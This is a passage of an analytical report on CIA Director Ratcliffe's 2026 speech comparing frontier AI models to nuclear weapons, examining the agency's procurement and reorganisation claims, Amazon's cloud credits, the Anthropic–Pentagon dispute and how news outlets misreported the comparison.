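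In the prepared text, Ratcliffe described six months as a target, saying the CIA was "moving towards our goal of completing most acquisitions within six months". Insurance Journal and *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (Bennet, 2026) also reported it as a goal. But The Record and GovCIO Media's *AI Center Stage in New Federal Science, Intelligence Initiatives* reported that the CIA had already cut the time to about six months, and Amazon said it was under six. Just before mentioning the goal, Ratcliffe had said "we had to do better. And we have", which made the mistake easy to make.

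It is also unclear whether the six months include the security review. The February announcement covered the time from defining a need to receiving permission to operate the technology, which would include the review. In the speech, however, Ratcliffe described buying and security assessment as separate stages and then set a goal for "acquisitions". If the goal covers only buying and the review still takes nine months, the total would be 15 months.

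That difference matters a great deal for frontier models, because an agency that needed 15 months from April 2026 to obtain Mythos Preview would get it in July 2027, more than a year after the release of Mythos 5. A standing contract for a company's models would make the delay less serious, since the CIA could get new versions without starting again. Its security staff might still want to check each one.

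As evidence of progress, Ratcliffe cited "nearly 400 acquisitions in just 6 months", or about 15 a week. He said the same number would previously have taken several years, but gave no earlier count. He also did not say how much the acquisitions cost, how many involved AI or how many were renewals. An acquisition could be a licence for a single program or a new computer network for the whole agency.

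The number of purchases is also weak evidence of how long each one took. The CIA could have completed 400 purchases in the first half of 2026 that it had started in 2023. The framework was less than five months old when Ratcliffe spoke, so any purchase the agency had both started and finished under it must have taken less time than that. Slower purchases started under the framework would not yet have been counted.

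A better test would be to count how many of the purchases the CIA began in, say, March 2026 were in use, with security approval, by September. The agency does not appear to have published such a figure. It has good reason to keep some purchases secret, since other countries could learn its capabilities from a list, but an average waiting time would reveal very little.

### The Office of Corporate Partnerships

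Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with", partly because it had coordinated its approaches to companies poorly. The Office of Corporate Partnerships is supposed to give companies a single point of contact. In his prepared text, he did not say when the office opened, how many people work there or whether it can sign contracts.

The CIA had tried something similar before. According to GovCon Wire, Gallina set up a team called Digital Futures to help companies that had no relationship with the agency find the right people inside it. In 2024 the team introduced more than 350 new suppliers. Her directorate also held a pitch day for AI products, for which 103 companies submitted 203 ideas and the CIA chose 46 companies to pitch. These figures show that companies were interested, but not how many sold anything to the agency.

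Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, writes that the new office has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The prepared text does not support this. In it, Ratcliffe says he invited those companies' leaders to the CIA himself, some of them early in his tenure, and does not credit the office with the meetings.

In September, the CIA's *Technology Collaboration* web page still directed interested companies to "multiple avenues". It listed the agency's research laboratory, a team called Digital Gateway, the procurement office and three outside bodies, but not the Office of Corporate Partnerships. The page may have been out of date, but a startup relying on it would have had to work out which of the six organisations to approach, which is the problem the new office is meant to solve. A company the size of Google needs the office less, since its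 leaders can meet the director.

### The digital directorate and the cyber centre

The Directorate of Digital Innovation, which began work in 2015, was the CIA's first new directorate since 1963, according to the agency. It brought together hacking for intelligence, cyber defence, data science, computer systems and open-source intelligence (information anyone can obtain, such as news reports and social media posts). The CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI* describes the directorate as a response to the agency's growing need to understand and use digital technology.

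Ratcliffe renamed it the Directorate of Mission Systems and removed its offensive cyber and open-source intelligence work. The Record dates this change to 2025, while the prepared text describes it only as recent. Ratcliffe did not say who had taken over the open-source work, a surprising omission in a speech about AI, because sorting and translating large amounts of public text is one of the things language models do best.

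The Center for Cyber Intelligence does the offensive work. It had been part of the digital directorate since 2015, until Ratcliffe made it a mission centre in October 2025. Mission centres combine spies, analysts and technical staff from across the agency to work on one region or subject. The centre's leaders now report directly to him and have priority for staff and other resources, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*. The CIA told Congress but made no public announcement at the time.

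In the same reorganisation that promoted one technology centre, the CIA broke up another, a mission centre that the Biden administration had created partly to find new technology the agency could use. Other offices doing similar work took over its functions, and this may have removed some duplication.

Ratcliffe said the cyber centre and the new directorate would "deter, degrade, and disrupt attacks on our critical infrastructure". A former CIA official doubted that they would deter attacks, telling The Record that the Pentagon would carry out any cyber operations the United States wanted to use as a deterrent. The CIA hacks mainly to gather intelligence, and a secret operation can hardly deter people who don't know about it.

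The centre's history also complicates its relations with technology companies. In 2017 WikiLeaks published Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking tools and documents which revealed that the agency knew of unrepaired flaws in Apple and Android phones. Google, which makes Android, was among the companies whose leaders Ratcliffe invited to the CIA. When the agency finds a flaw in a partner's product, it can tell the company or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. It will probably face that choice much more often because of frontier models, but Ratcliffe did not discuss it in his prepared text.

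### The data sprint

The "aggressive data sprint" is an effort to make the CIA's own information easier to search and combine. Ratcliffe promised common data standards across the agency and training for officers. He gave no deadline or measure of success.

This may do more for the CIA's use of AI than any single purchase. If one office records a suspect's name in Arabic script and another uses two different English spellings, a model that can search only one office's files will miss the connection, however capable it is. But intelligence agencies keep files apart on purpose, to protect sources and limit what any one employee can steal. A court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former software engineer in the cyber centre, over the Vault 7 leak. If the CIA joins up its data without strict limits on access, the next leak could be much larger.

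### Amazon as host and supplier

Amazon, which hosted the speech, had a commercial interest in it. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a contract reported to be worth $600 million. AWS says it began supporting classified work in 2014 and was approved for every level of classification in 2017. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for its next cloud programme, so AWS must now compete for work it once had largely to itself.

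At the summit, AWS offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030. According to Channel Dive, agencies earn the credits by reaching stages in their move to AWS rather than by signing a contract. For example, an agency gets credits for moving a database from its own servers. Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, said the company would share the cost of moving and pay for the engineering when agencies modernised their systems.

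All 18 US intelligence agencies can use the programme, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). If they shared the full amount equally, each would get about $56 million, or $13 million a year. Levy said the offer copied an earlier one for civilian agencies, which GSA (2025), the government's central purchasing agency, had also valued at up to $1 billion. The credits are small compared with Amazon's other plans. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reports that the company may spend $50 billion on computing for the US government.

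GovCIO Media also reported that Ratcliffe indicated the CIA would use the credits. This makes Amazon's account of his remarks more credible, even though the prepared text does not mention the credits.

Amazon says the credits help agencies escape "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on a supplier that is expensive to leave. But an agency that moves its data to AWS becomes more dependent on AWS, and must pay full price once the credits run out. The offer could still be good for the CIA, because it has to run AI somewhere that can hold secret data, and old servers may not be powerful enough.

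Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, so it also has an interest in which models the government uses, although its own researchers' findings about Fable 5 helped lead to the June restrictions.

### AI at the CIA and the role of people

Deputy director Michael Ellis gave more detail than Ratcliffe about the CIA's use of AI. In a speech on 9 April, he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also said it had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, which covers how rivals such as China use advanced AI.

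Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that nobody was involved in writing the report, a stronger claim than Defense One's. Neither article gives the report's subject or says whether an analyst checked it before anyone relied on it.

Ellis expected AI "coworkers" in all the CIA's analysis software within two years, according to Semafor. They would draft key judgements, edit text and check drafts against the agency's professional standards. He said officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Amazon reports that analysts already use language models to translate foreign material and look for information they might otherwise miss.

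Both men said people would remain in charge. Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Ratcliffe said in June that only people could decide which path to follow, and Enikos reports that in December he again said final decisions should stay with humans. Neither man is known to have cited a written rule that puts this principle into practice.

The principle doesn't specify how much checking an analyst must do. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and often the only part that a busy official reads. An analyst who approves a model's draft in five minutes has formally made the decision, but has contributed very little compared with one who spends two days checking the draft against the original reports. A useful rule would specify what the analyst has to check and require a record of how often analysts reject the model's conclusions.

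### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over who should set the limits on military use of AI. Anthropic refused to ease restrictions that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated its products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court when Ratcliffe spoke.

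Insurance Journal dates the designation to March, while Just Security dates it to February. Both dates can be right because Hegseth announced the decision on 27 February and Anthropic received formal notice in early March.

The government was reasonably concerned that if the CIA built its work around one model, the model's owner could disrupt an operation by changing its terms. Anthropic's position was also reasonable, since suppliers often limit how customers may use their products. The designation went much further than ending a contract. The law behind it is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying, but Anthropic was designated for openly refusing to allow certain uses.

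The dispute affected the CIA too. In his April speech, Ellis warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the CIA could do with AI, and said the agency wanted several suppliers. Defense One notes that he did not name Anthropic, but the company was the obvious example.

Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the list of organisations that the Commerce Department approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June included government agencies. Officials apparently considered the company too risky to rely on but did not want to give up its best model. It has not been publicly reported whether the CIA was one of the approved agencies.

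### Trump's memorandum on AI and national security

In June 2026, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers, according to Collins. It also told them to use several providers and seek assurances of uninterrupted access. According to Insurance Journal, the memorandum did not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires.

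In his speech, Ratcliffe followed the memorandum closely on speed but said little about using a variety of AI suppliers. He praised several companies but set no target for how many the CIA should use. Having several would protect the agency if one raised its prices, changed its terms or had a technical failure. But each new supplier needs vetting and each new model may need a security review, which adds to the work Ratcliffe is trying to reduce.

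Using models from several developers would also give less protection if they all ran on the same cloud. AWS sells other companies' models as well as its own, so if the CIA used three developers' models through AWS, a dispute with one developer would leave it with two, but an AWS failure could cut off all three. The migration credits encourage agencies to put more of their work on one cloud, although the CIA can still buy from the other companies in its cloud programme.

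A supplier also can't guarantee an intelligence agency uninterrupted access to a model, because another part of the government could cause a shutdown. In the same month as the memorandum, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. An agency could protect itself better by running a copy of the model on its own secure computers, if the developer agreed and the government exempted such copies from any future restriction.

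### Progress by December 2026

The reorganisation took place. Ratcliffe's official CIA biography lists the Directorate of Mission Systems and the cyber mission centre among the organisations he established. There is much less public evidence about purchasing. In the five months after the speech, the CIA does not appear to have updated its figure of 400 acquisitions or said whether it met the six-month goal.

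The clearest new step came in October, when the Pentagon announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the CIA launched in 1999 to find and fund useful startups. In-Q-Tel will look for companies in six areas, including applied AI, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology, and examine their products. The Pentagon will find military units to adopt the products that pass and wants prototypes to reach battlefield evaluations within 12 months, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026).

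The agreement mainly gives the Pentagon better access to a network that the CIA has used for more than 25 years, so it is weak evidence that the CIA itself now buys faster. But it fits Ratcliffe's claim that the United States has to put technology to use before its rivals do. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge of the Pentagon office, similarly said that superiority would go to whoever delivered a capability to troops fastest rather than whoever invented it.

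## How the comparison was received from June to August 2026

News outlets in the Americas, Europe and Asia reported Ratcliffe's comparison within a few days of the speech, and most repeated it without debating it. AFP put the comparison in its headline and connected it to the June restrictions. Reporters who cover government technology wrote mainly about purchasing and reorganisation. Several other outlets changed what Ratcliffe had said when they retold the story.

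### What each outlet put first

AFP's report opens with the nuclear comparison. The Portuguese version, in Estado de Minas, quotes Ratcliffe's sentence in the second paragraph, then covers the government's change of policy and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in four paragraphs. It mentions the CIA's reorganisation in half a sentence at the end and omits faster purchasing.

FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* is much longer and never mentions nuclear weapons. It quotes Ratcliffe's promise to get the best tools to his officers and his call for "smart risks", which both come soon after the comparison in the prepared text. So the reporter, Billy Mitchell, probably knew about the comparison and decided that the rest was more useful to his readers, many of whom work in government technology or sell to the government.

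Other American reporters made similar choices. DiMolfetta (2026) took the headline *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* from Ratcliffe's remarks about accepting risk. The Washington Examiner wrote about his plans to speed up AI adoption at an agency "known for being slow to adapt", and Bennet wrote about procurement reform.

Bloomberg's story, which Insurance Journal republished, falls somewhere in between. It opens with Ratcliffe's promise to use more AI and quantum computing, then presents the comparison as part of his argument for moving quickly. It discusses Anthropic only because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and doesn't mention the export controls. Its closest parallel is a January speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to speed up the military's use of AI.

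| Report | Opening subject | Where the comparison appears | June restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, in Estado de Minas | The nuclear comparison | First sentence | Four paragraphs, with the change of policy |
| Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | Faster use of AI and quantum computing | Second paragraph | None |
| The Record | Changes in how the CIA uses technology | Third paragraph | None |
| FedScoop | Reorganised technology and purchasing offices | Nowhere | None |

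The CIA's own publicity resembled the technology press's coverage. On the day of the speech, the agency posted on X about "major moves in CIA's tech revolution". The post, reproduced in RT en Español's *Armas nucleares digitales* (2026), lists "Quicker acquisitions, broad AI adoption, streamlined commercial access, and a new Directorate" but does not mention nuclear weapons or restrictions. It shows what the agency most wanted people to notice, although a short post has to leave most things out.

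AFP had good reason to lead with the comparison, because a CIA director likening commercial products to nuclear weapons is more newsworthy than a new procurement office. But its report told readers very little about why Ratcliffe had given the speech. FedScoop didn't mention the comparison, which takes up about 2% of the prepared text, and its coverage came closest to matching the time Ratcliffe spent on each subject.

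### How a tacit defence became an open one

AFP called the comparison a "tacit defense" of the restrictions, making clear that this was its reporter's interpretation. Several later versions omitted the word "tacit".

TechOrbit prints AFP's English sentence on the same page as an Arabic summary whose label translates as "AI summary". According to the summary, Ratcliffe made the comparison to defend the policy. The summary also mentions a strategic warning about AI spreading without oversight, which is not in the prepared text. The headline of a French article on Developpez.com, *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang*, also presents defending the controls as his purpose. Lao Động writes that he compared the models to nuclear weapons, "thereby defending" the administration's position.

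The Russian computer security site SecurityLab went further on 2 July, reporting that Ratcliffe had linked strict control to the risk that rivals would steal American technology and use it against the United States. He did talk about theft, but in the prepared text that passage leads into the CIA's own reforms. Bursa went furthest, crediting him with arguing that AI's effect on national security justifies unprecedented control over access.

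These changes turn a guess about Ratcliffe's motives into a position he supposedly took. Someone who read only Bursa would think the CIA director had publicly called for the government to control who may use commercial AI models. A supporter of the restrictions could then cite him as an authority, and an opponent could attack him for an argument he is not known to have made.

The writers had little to check their versions against, because the CIA did not post the prepared text until 16 July. But SecurityLab linked to AFP's English story, so it could have checked its version against AFP's cautious wording.

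Bursa was also out of date when it reported on 2 July that Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public, because the model had returned the day before. This made Ratcliffe seem to be defending a ban still in force. Lao Động and SecurityLab reported that the model was returning or had returned.

### Changes to the comparison itself

One mistake grew as outlets repeated it. Bloomberg had joined the comparison to a separate passage in Ratcliffe's speech, about AI, quantum computing and biotechnology "rewriting the reality of conflict". RT en Español, a Russian state outlet that cited Bloomberg, then reported that the "new weapons" were redefining conflict. Its report left out quantum computing and biotechnology and treated Ratcliffe's figure of speech as a literal class of weapon.

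Bloomberg's sentence still reflects the general point of Ratcliffe's argument, since he made the comparison while urging the CIA to move faster than its rivals. RT also conveys the urgency, but a reader could easily conclude that the United States was racing to respond to weapons that already existed.

Slavo (2026) made that mistake outright in *CIA Issues AI-Powered Nuclear Weapons Warning*, an article on the survivalist blog SHTF Plan. He wrote that the CIA had warned that nuclear weapons powered by AI could worsen rivalries between countries already at war. Ratcliffe said nothing about putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. Arms-control specialists do debate this, which makes the mistake more misleading, because a reader who knows of the debate would find the headline believable.

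Translators also changed the strength of Ratcliffe's comparison. AFP's Portuguese version renders "not misplaced" as "não seria disparatado" (roughly "it would not be absurd"), which is slightly weaker. Lao Động's English edition uses "it would not be an exaggeration", which is stronger because it implies that the models really are as powerful as the weapons. It also omits "akin to" and refers to considering the capabilities "as digital nuclear weapons".

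Sputnik's Chinese service added a condition about improper use, which turns the remark into a warning about misuse. Without that condition, the comparison also covers models that work as intended for the CIA, which Ratcliffe wanted his officers to have. Sputnik's opening sentence also attributes the view to "the US authorities", and its headline attributes it to the White House.

Haste is a better explanation for most of these errors than deliberate distortion, even though the Russian state owns both RT and Sputnik. Sputnik also misreported a part of the speech that had no propaganda value. It said a new technology department would cut the CIA's wait for new technology from three years to six months, but Ratcliffe credited a new purchasing framework and procurement executive. Outlets with no connection to Russia made errors at least as large.

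The largest error about the order of events is in *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "in response" to Ratcliffe's comparison. The controls were already 18 days old when he spoke. The entry is also dated 29 June, a day before he made the comparison. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

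The summary may have reversed cause and effect because news stories such as AFP's describe the speech before the controls. A person or a program could mistake that for the order of events.

The same entry classifies the story as a hazard, meaning that AI could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. It cites the export controls and the comparisons to nuclear weapons as signs of a "credible risk". Neither is independent evidence of what the models can do, because Ratcliffe cited no evidence and officials can restrict a product that turns out to be safe. A researcher who counted the entry as evidence of danger would be counting Ratcliffe's opinion. The entry would also mislead a study of how speeches affect policy, because it records an effect that never happened.

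### Replies to Ratcliffe

AFP's Portuguese story and the reports by Bloomberg, The Record and FedScoop do not quote anyone responding to Ratcliffe, whether members of Congress, AI companies, arms-control specialists, AI researchers or the Chinese government. The versions by Lao Động, Bursa, SecurityLab, RT and Sputnik don't either. These are all early reports, so they can't show whether anyone responded later in the summer.

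The closest thing to a company's view is a post that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June, four days before the speech. Lao Động quotes him as writing "I don't think this is the optimal process" to explain the limited release of GPT-5.6. He was objecting to how the government was handling the release, and someone who accepted the nuclear comparison could agree with him. On the day of the speech, Anthropic posted an announcement to customers about the end of the controls, but it was not responding to Ratcliffe.

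Tian Feng in Global Times, Horowitz and Kahn, and the security experts who opposed the controls all made their criticisms before Ratcliffe's speech, so none of them were responding to it.

UNDEF and SecurityLab both mention unnamed critics who say the restrictions amount to a licensing system. UNDEF adds that there is no formal framework for one. The passages are similar enough that both may come from AFP's English story, so they are weak evidence that many people made this complaint.

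SecurityLab itself doubted that letting officials vet OpenAI's customers would do much for national security when the Chinese company Zhipu AI had just released its GLM-5.2 model. This is the early coverage's best argument against the restrictions, but SecurityLab doesn't show that GLM-5.2 can do what GPT-5.6 can, because it doesn't compare them.

The best defence of the comparison is the argument about strategic assets in the Spanish introduction that UNDEF placed above an English article from militaryai.ai. This argument has the advantage of not requiring the models to be as destructive as a bomb. But the introduction presents strategic value as Ratcliffe's reason for the comparison. In the English article, "strategic national security asset" is the writer's description of American policy, and the article doesn't quote Ratcliffe giving that reason.

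Calling something a strategic asset also doesn't settle who should be able to buy it. The United States sells fighter aircraft to its allies, and it could treat a model the same way. The argument is much stronger for keeping powerful models from hostile governments than for keeping them from the general public.

### Later use of the phrase

On 16 July, the CIA posted the prepared text of the speech, which included the comparison. This shows that Ratcliffe had planned the line. It also suggests that the agency did not regret it after two weeks of headlines, although removing a widely quoted sentence would have attracted more attention than leaving it in.

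SecurityLab wrote that people in American national security circles were increasingly comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but it gave no names or examples, and such comparisons were familiar before June. The early coverage therefore doesn't establish that any other official or legislator had taken up Ratcliffe's phrase, and it appeared too early to show whether anyone did by the end of August.

Another official's use of the phrase would not necessarily show that the speech had been influential, because Ratcliffe had discussed the comparison with presidential advisers, and one of them could have used it later without borrowing it from him.

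Intelligence agencies were already warning about AI and cyberattacks in other terms. In June, the Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that cyber warfare could become a critical threat within months, according to RT en Español. A headline linked in a Sputnik story connects the warning to AI and dates it to 23 June or earlier. That was at least a week before Ratcliffe made his comparison, and unlike the comparison, the warning specified a type of harm and a rough date. Ratcliffe used the phrase again in December, according to Enikos.
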